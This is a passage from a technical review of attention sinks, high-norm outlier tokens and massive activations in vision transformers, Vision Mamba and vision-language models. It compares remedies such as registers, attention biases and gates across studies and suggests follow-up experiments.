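The team kept the four registers for all its other experiments, saying they gave the best performance. That is true for ImageNet, but the model without a remedy did slightly better on ADE20k. The differences are small enough that the norms are the more useful result. The norms agree with Baxevanakis and colleagues, who confirmed that registers remove the outliers from DINOv2-giant without harming its performance.

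Both bias remedies came from An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. Despite its name, "value gating" doesn't gate anything. It adds a learned constant $v'$ to the attention output:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j + v'$$

The attention bias instead competes for attention. If token $i$ gives it a share $b_i$, the output becomes

$$o_i = (1-b_i)\sum_j A_{ij}v_j + b_i v'$$

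where $A_{ij}$ are the weights without the bias. With $b_i = 0.99$, the ordinary update shrinks to 1%. The attention bias can therefore suppress an update, while the added constant can't.

This difference mattered in language models. An and colleagues found that either an attention bias or an explicit scaling factor that depends on the input prevented outliers in GPT-2-style models, but a fixed constant did not. They concluded that outliers scale updates according to context. This agrees with the results for gates and with the earlier finding that massive activations don't form in language models with explicit attention biases.

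In DINOv3, the attention bias only partly worked, while the constant seemed to remove the outliers. This is the clearest evidence in these comparisons of a difference between the two kinds of model. Unlike a register, an attention bias can't hold information about an individual image, so the model might be using the remaining high-norm patches for something that needs image content, as Darcet and colleagues originally proposed.

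A less interesting possibility is that some heads learned to use patches before they learned to use the bias, and longer training might have removed the remaining high-norm patches. Jiang and colleagues' repair of OpenCLIP-B doesn't settle this, because they switched off the register neurons before adding their biases, so high-norm patches couldn't form. DINOv3 could use both patches and biases. Replacing the value vectors of its remaining high-norm patches with those from another image would test whether the patches' content matters.

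The result for the added constant is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large constant can hide outliers without removing their cause. Suppose an outlier has a norm of 400 and an ordinary patch has a norm of 50. Adding the same vector of length 380, at right angles to both, raises their norms to about 552 and 383. The outlier was eight times as long as the ordinary patch and is now 1.4 times as long, although the difference between the two vectors hasn't changed. *DINOv3* reports higher norms overall with this remedy, so something similar may have happened there. Measuring attention to the former outliers, or subtracting the average patch before taking norms, would show whether the outliers remain.

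Registers also left a few channels with extremely large values in the 7-billion-parameter model. These values appeared in all patches and images, and they grew with depth and during training. Penalising these channels during training reduced performance, but removing them from the finished model changed little. gpt-oss also still has outlier channels, so a remedy for unusual tokens can leave unusual channels in place in both kinds of model.

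### Registers in a model without softmax

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mamba®*, added registers to Vision Mamba, an image model without attention. It reads the patches one after another and carries a summary, called the state, from each patch to the next:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The model processes each image forwards and backwards and averages the results. No set of weights has to sum to one. The matrices $\bar A_t$ and $\bar B_t$ depend on a step size that the model computes from the patch. As the step size approaches zero, $\bar A_t$ approaches the identity and $\bar B_t$ approaches zero, so the patch leaves the state unchanged and the model can ignore it without a sink.

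Even so, Vision Mamba has high-norm tokens in the background, and more of them than vision transformers do. They appear even in its smallest version. Their average norm exceeds 4,000 by layer 23, while norms in early layers are below 100. They also contain global information. Wang and colleagues classified ImageNet images with 81.0% accuracy using only the average of the 5% of tokens with the highest norms. Averaging all tokens gave 81.1%, and averaging the 80% with the lowest norms gave 79.3%. The gap between the high-norm and low-norm groups is small compared with the differences between single tokens in DINOv2, but averaging many tokens probably helps the low-norm group.

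Placing 12 registers at even intervals among the patches greatly reduced the number of high-norm tokens. It also raised the base model's ImageNet accuracy from 81.8% to 82.9%, a much larger gain than registers usually bring in vision transformers. However, Wang and colleagues also changed the output by combining all the registers into the summary that the model uses for classification. When they used only one of the 12 registers for the summary, accuracy was 81.7%, no better than without registers. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the registers rather than from moving high norms out of the image.

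The position of the registers also affects accuracy, which fell to 82.1% when they were all put at the start. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compares each register in this model to an attention head, because different registers respond to different parts of an image. The registers seem to act partly as several summary tokens, which is a different function from absorbing surplus attention.

If the artifacts are the same phenomenon, softmax can't be necessary for it, and explanations based on surplus attention are at best incomplete. If they are different phenomena, registers can remedy more than one, so their success in two kinds of model is weak evidence of a shared cause.

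The second possibility seems more likely to me. High-norm tokens cover much of the background in Vision Mamba at every model size, whereas in DINOv2-giant they make up about 2% of patches, and they are absent from the outputs of smaller DINOv2 models. Shi and colleagues' lazy aggregation would explain the Vision Mamba pattern more naturally because it doesn't depend on softmax, but it doesn't explain the size of the norms.

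Vision Mamba differs from a vision transformer in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the role of softmax. A better test would be to train a large vision transformer with unnormalised sigmoid attention, as Gu and colleagues did with language models. If high-norm patches still formed, surplus attention could not be their only cause.

### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Language models | Vision models | What the pair supports |
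|---|---|---|---|
| Extra learned token | Serves as a dedicated sink for streaming text | Removes high-norm patches from DINOv2 and DINOv3; reduces them in Vision Mamba | Little, because the remedy is so general |
| Clipped softmax | Works in BERT; fails in OPT, perhaps because of the causal mask | Shrinks outliers in ViT-S/16, but only at some settings | A partly shared link to softmax |
| Gate on head outputs | Removes most of the sink and the massive activations | Shrinks outliers in ViT-S/16; removes no-op sinks but not broadcast sinks in ViT-L | A shared need to suppress updates, which may not explain all vision sinks |
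| Attention bias | Prevents outliers in GPT-2-style models | Works partly in DINOv3; restores OpenCLIP-B's accuracy after the register neurons are off | A shared need, with a possible further role for patches in DINOv3 |
| Constant added to the attention output | Does not prevent outliers in GPT-2-style models | Leaves no clear outliers in DINOv3, but raises norms overall | A possible difference, if the outliers are really gone |
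| Learned sink logit | Conflicting results for gpt-oss | Untested | Nothing yet |
| Normalised patch embeddings | Not applicable | Shrink outliers in ViT-S/16 about as much as gates do | A source of outliers at the image input |

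## What happens when a vision encoder feeds a language model?

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP, with a language model. The encoder turns the image into patch tokens, and a projector, usually a small MLP, converts each patch token into a vector of the size the language model uses. These vectors, here called image tokens, enter the language model along with the user's question, and the model processes the whole sequence under its causal mask. In LLaVA, a widely copied open design, the encoder and the language model come from separate training runs. Developers first train the projector, then fine-tune it together with the language model on questions about images.

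An image token can become a sink in two ways. It may come from a patch that already had a high norm in the encoder, or the language model may add a massive activation to a token that looked ordinary when it entered. Both kinds of sink appear in the language model's residual stream, so researchers can compare them channel by channel, which they can't do across two separate networks.

### One kind of visual sink or two?

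*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave the earlier account of visual sinks in these models. The researchers found image tokens, mostly in the background, with large values in the same channels as the language model's text sink. Because of this match, and because both kinds of sink appeared in early layers, they attributed both to one mechanism inherited from the language model. Removing the visual sinks had little effect on performance in the tasks they tested. Moving attention from the visual sinks to other image tokens in selected heads improved the models' answers.

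Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that this account may mix up two kinds of sink. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they count an image token as a sink made by the encoder if its norm in the encoder is above 100. Three to five tokens per image exceed this threshold, while most have norms below 60. They count a token as a sink made by the language model if, after RMSNorm, its magnitude is at least 20 in channel 1415 or 2533. These are the two massive channels of Llama-2-7B, on which LLaVA's language model is based.

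The encoder-made sinks had their largest values in channels 982, 2494 and 3263 of the language model, regardless of the image or question. The two kinds of sink therefore use different channels in this model, and Luo and colleagues found the same separation in three other models. If the channels are this distinct, Kang and colleagues' criterion, which used only the channels of the language model's own sinks, would mostly have missed the encoder-made sinks rather than counted them with the language model's own.

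The new channels develop during training, rather than just carrying over the encoder's large values. Luo and colleagues tracked the encoder-made sinks while training a 3-billion-parameter model. While only the projector was learning, no channel stood out, and the largest values were between about 4 and 9. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, channel 743 had reached 44.0, and it was still the largest after 3,600 steps. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the projector and language model must have developed this response to the encoder's high-norm patches. That model had a separate projector for the sinks, which may have made the response easier to learn.

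Luo and colleagues describe the encoder's sinks as partially propagated into the language model but give no survival rate for the projector. They do report how much attention each kind of token received, on average, while the model wrote its answers to 1,000 questions:

| Model | Encoder-made sink | Sink made by the language model | Other image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B | 0.72% | 1.81% | 0.13% |
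| TinyLLaVA-3B | 3.29% | 3.67% | 0.11% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 1.17% | 0.54% | 0.32% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.13% | 1.27% | 0.15% |

A sink created by the encoder received about 4 to 30 times as much attention as an ordinary image token, but these sinks are still weak compared with sinks in text. Four tokens at 1.13% each receive less than 5% of the attention in total, whereas Gu and colleagues counted the first token as a sink only if it received more than 30% on its own.

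### Does the language model benefit from the encoder's sinks?

Linear probes on the encoder's sinks gave results much like those of Darcet and colleagues. With CLIP features, a probe on the sinks identified the object's class, out of ten, in 86.5% of images, compared with 51.2% for a probe on five random other patches. For the image's brightness, which had four levels, the accuracies were 65.3% and 36.1%. The sinks were hardly better than the other patches for predicting which quarter of the image contained the object, at 31.0% against 29.5%, with chance at 25%.

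Luo and colleagues also passed image tokens through the language model while preventing them from exchanging information, and recorded the word it predicted from each. In 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the model predicted words for the main object far more often from the encoder's sinks than from other tokens. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because the language model's own layers turned the token into a word. The test doesn't show how much the model relies on the sinks when it has all the other tokens.

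Luo and colleagues gave LLaVA-7B only the encoder-made sinks, about 0.5% of the image tokens. Its geometry score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, rose from 20.9 to 30.1, but its score for judging object positions on the MME benchmark fell from 133 to 55. They conclude that the sinks contain a summary that helps with questions about the whole image. But removing 99.5% of the image tokens might also raise the geometry score by making the model rely more on the question's text, whichever tokens were left. Testing the model with the same number of ordinary patch tokens would separate these explanations.

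Methods that keep all the tokens bring smaller gains. Luo and colleagues moved the sinks to the front of the image sequence, where every later image token can attend to them despite the causal mask. In six models, this raised MathVista scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points and the average of four general benchmarks by at most 0.42. They tested four of the models for significance on MathVista and MME, and the gains were significant at the 0.05 level in three, two of them narrowly (p = 0.044 and 0.049).

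Their other method, DIYSink, trains one projector for the sinks and another for the remaining patches, then chooses or weights the two groups according to the question. With learned weights, LLaVA-7B's average on the general benchmarks rose by only 0.04 points. A TinyLLaVA model built on the language model Phi-2 gained 5.79 points, but the sinks can't explain all of that gain. On GQA, one of the four benchmarks, DIYSink raised the model's score from 51.1 to 59.8, and the same trained model scored 60.0 when Luo and colleagues left out the sinks.

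Luo and colleagues call the information in these sinks "vital", which seems too strong because the language model also receives the other patches. Jiang and colleagues had earlier moved the high norms out of another LLaVA model's image tokens without changing its average benchmark score. The encoder's sinks contain a usable summary, but the language model can apparently get most of that information elsewhere.

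### When the language model creates the massive activation

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, studied the other kind of sink in 25 vision-language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each with the text-only language model it was built from. Their first problem was deciding what counts as a massive activation at an image token. If $D$ is the set of channels in which the text-only model has its massive activations, two possible measures for token $i$ are

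$$\phi_i = \frac{\max_{d \in D} |x_i[d]|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_i)}, \qquad \Psi_i = \frac{\max_{d \in D} |x_i[d]|}{\mathrm{median}_{j,k}\, |x_j[k]|}$$

where RMS is the root mean square of the token's own coordinates and the median covers all tokens and channels in the layer. Kang and colleagues used $\phi \geq 20$. Suppose a token has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the rest equal to 1. Then $\phi$ is about 54. If every image token looks like this, $\phi$ marks all of them, although none stands out from the others. They share an outlier channel and have no massive activation. This is close to what happened in practice, as $\phi \geq 20$ selected between 83% and 100% of the image tokens in 21 of the 25 models.

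Ngnawé and colleagues instead required $\Psi \geq 1{,}000$ and a magnitude of at least 100, which is essentially the original definition of a massive activation. They call an image token that meets both conditions a visual spike. Of the 25 models, fifteen had no visual spikes, and ten had them on 1.7% to 100% of the 300 photographs, depending on the model. The choice of threshold hardly matters, because the highest $\Psi$ was at most 877 in each of the fifteen models and at least 5,278 in each of the ten.

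Four of the models that Kang and colleagues studied are among the fifteen without spikes. LLaVA-1.5-7B comes closest to the threshold. In that model, the early block that creates the massive activation at the text token also adds values in the hundreds to a few image tokens. Kang and colleagues' account therefore holds in a weaker form for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they used to set their criterion, but it doesn't describe vision-language models in general.

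The attention results mostly matched the stricter measure. I counted a run as having a sink if an image token received at least 30% of the attention going to the image. In nine of the ten models, about 97% of runs with a spike had a sink, compared with under 1% of runs without a spike. Molmo2-8B had a sink in only 24% to 34% of its runs, although it always had spikes. LLaVA-1.5-13B had a sink in some runs without a spike, which can also happen in language models.

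### The same channels, but usually a different trigger

To make sure that the language model had created the spikes, Ngnawé and colleagues excluded image tokens that entered it with a value of 100 or more in the relevant channels. The remaining spikes resemble those at text positions in some respects only:

| Property | Text token | Image token, in the ten models with visual spikes |
|---|---|---|
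| Channels | Fixed for each model | The same ones |
| Component that adds the value | One MLP in most of the models | One MLP |
| Depth in Qwen3-VL-8B | Block 6 | Block 16 |
| Location | An initial position | Varies with the image |
| Condition for activation | A short vector at the first position | Alignment with one particular direction |

The text and image spikes appear in different blocks in nine of the ten models. The exception is Pixtral-12B, where block 2 creates both. Ngnawé and colleagues calculated each block's trigger, the input direction that makes its MLP add the most to channel $d$:

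$$t = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \; s_d\, w_d^\top h(u)$$

Here $h(u)$ contains the activations of the MLP's neurons for input $u$, $w_d$ contains their output weights for the channel, and $s_d$ is the sign of the observed spike. Just before the spike, the affected image token had a median cosine similarity with this direction of between 0.06 and 0.62, depending on the model. In nine of the ten models, 99% of the other image tokens were below 0.05. In Qwen3-4B, the language model behind two of the ten, the text and image blocks write to the same channel but respond to different inputs. Their triggers are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.057.

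A further experiment shows that image tokens rarely produce massive activations the way text tokens do because their vectors are too long. Ngnawé and colleagues placed single vectors at the first position of Qwen3-VL-4B's language model. Text tokens, whose vectors have a length of about 1.1 there, produced a massive activation every time. Image tokens, whose vectors have a length of about 40, did so in 0.5% of cases, but every time once they were scaled down to the length of a text token. The first token can attend only to itself, and the early blocks push its vector towards the trigger. This push changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one.

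Text training produces the block that creates the visual spikes. When Ngnawé and colleagues took the residual stream just before this block and passed it to the text-only model, that model produced the spike at the same image token on 66% to 100% of spiking images in seven of the ten pairs. When the text-only model was given only the image tokens at its input, it did not produce the spike, except in Pixtral's case. In most of these models, visual training therefore changed the earlier layers so that some image tokens trigger the block.

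Visual spikes also depend on the text sink. Blocking an image token's attention to the text sink prevented the spike on at least 75% of images in nine models. The attention shifted to other image tokens, whose value vectors were 1.9 to 6.5 times as long as the text sink's. Their contributions changed the token before it reached the trigger. The text sink seems to work much like a no-op sink, keeping the token's vector from changing too much.

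### Could the spikes still begin in the encoder?

The exclusion rule shows that the large value arose in the language model, but a token that passes the rule may still have had a high norm in the encoder. Luo and colleagues found that the encoder's sinks have their large values in different channels, so a high-norm patch could pass the rule and then gain a second set of large values in the language model.

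The location of the spikes leaves this possibility open. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how far each image token extends in the direction of the average of the other image tokens. The token that later spiked was in the lowest tenth on this measure in 43% to 97% of images, compared with 10% by chance. A high-norm patch from the encoder might also have an unusual direction, even if its part of the image looked like the surroundings.

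The content of the spike tokens is evidence against their being the encoder's sinks. When Ngnawé and colleagues filled every image position with a copy of the spike token, the descriptions from nine models named the scene for at most 12% of images, compared with at least 94% with the real tokens. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the encoder's sinks often led to the name of the main object. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Checking the spike tokens' norms in the encoder would settle the question.

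### Removing the visual spikes

Ngnawé and colleagues prevented spikes by removing the trigger direction from what the MLP receives:

$$x_i' = x_i - (t^\top x_i)\,t$$

They removed the direction for every image token, but only at the block that creates the spikes, and left the residual stream unchanged. Visual spikes disappeared in six models and became 45% to 81% less frequent in the other four. Removing a random direction instead had no effect on the spikes.

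Eight models gave the same answer before and after the edit to 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, and their scores for open questions and captions barely changed. According to the reported rates, about 610 of the 1,600 yes-or-no runs had a spike before the edit and about 104 after it, so the yes-or-no result isn't just due to images that had no spike to remove. Altering pixel values by at most 1/255 could also create or remove spikes in nine of the ten models, usually without changing the yes-or-no answer.

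Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, which have spikes on nearly every image, responded differently. After the edit, Molmo2-8B produced the same caption as before for only 53% of images and Pixtral-12B for only 13%, compared with 88% and 63% when a random direction was removed instead. Their scores did not fall overall, so the spikes affect what these two models write without clearly improving it.

The effect is much larger in text, where zeroing a handful of massive activations reduced Llama-2 to chance accuracy. A likely reason is that editing the image tokens leaves the text sink in place, so attention heads can still put surplus attention there. The visual spike may therefore be mostly redundant. A vision encoder running alone has no text sink, so we can't infer from this result whether its high-norm patches are equally dispensable.

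### One mechanism acting on two kinds of input

Visual spikes show that a language model can apply a mechanism learned from text to image tokens, but not that vision transformers have the same mechanism. The language model could create massive activations at image positions even if the encoder had no sinks. A shared cause would have to explain why two separately trained networks each develop sinks, whereas this finding only covers how one network responds to text and images.

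The fact that the encoder-made sinks use different channels isn't evidence against a shared cause either, because channel numbers are arbitrary and also differ between separately trained language models. Besides, the channels that Luo and colleagues found belong to the language model and, at least in the model they tracked, became prominent only during fine-tuning.

Neither study measured the angle between the two kinds of sink or compared the keys they produce. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that sinks among image tokens have keys similar to the text sink's key. Sorting those sinks by origin would show whether the language model attends to both kinds for the same reason. Even if their keys matched perfectly, that would mainly show how the language model had learned to use the encoder's output.

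Ngnawé and colleagues' trigger calculation could be more useful for the wider question of a shared cause if it were applied to the encoder itself. The calculation needs little more than the weights of the MLP that contains the register neurons, and it could show whether those neurons respond to the same kind of signal as the neurons in Llama-2.
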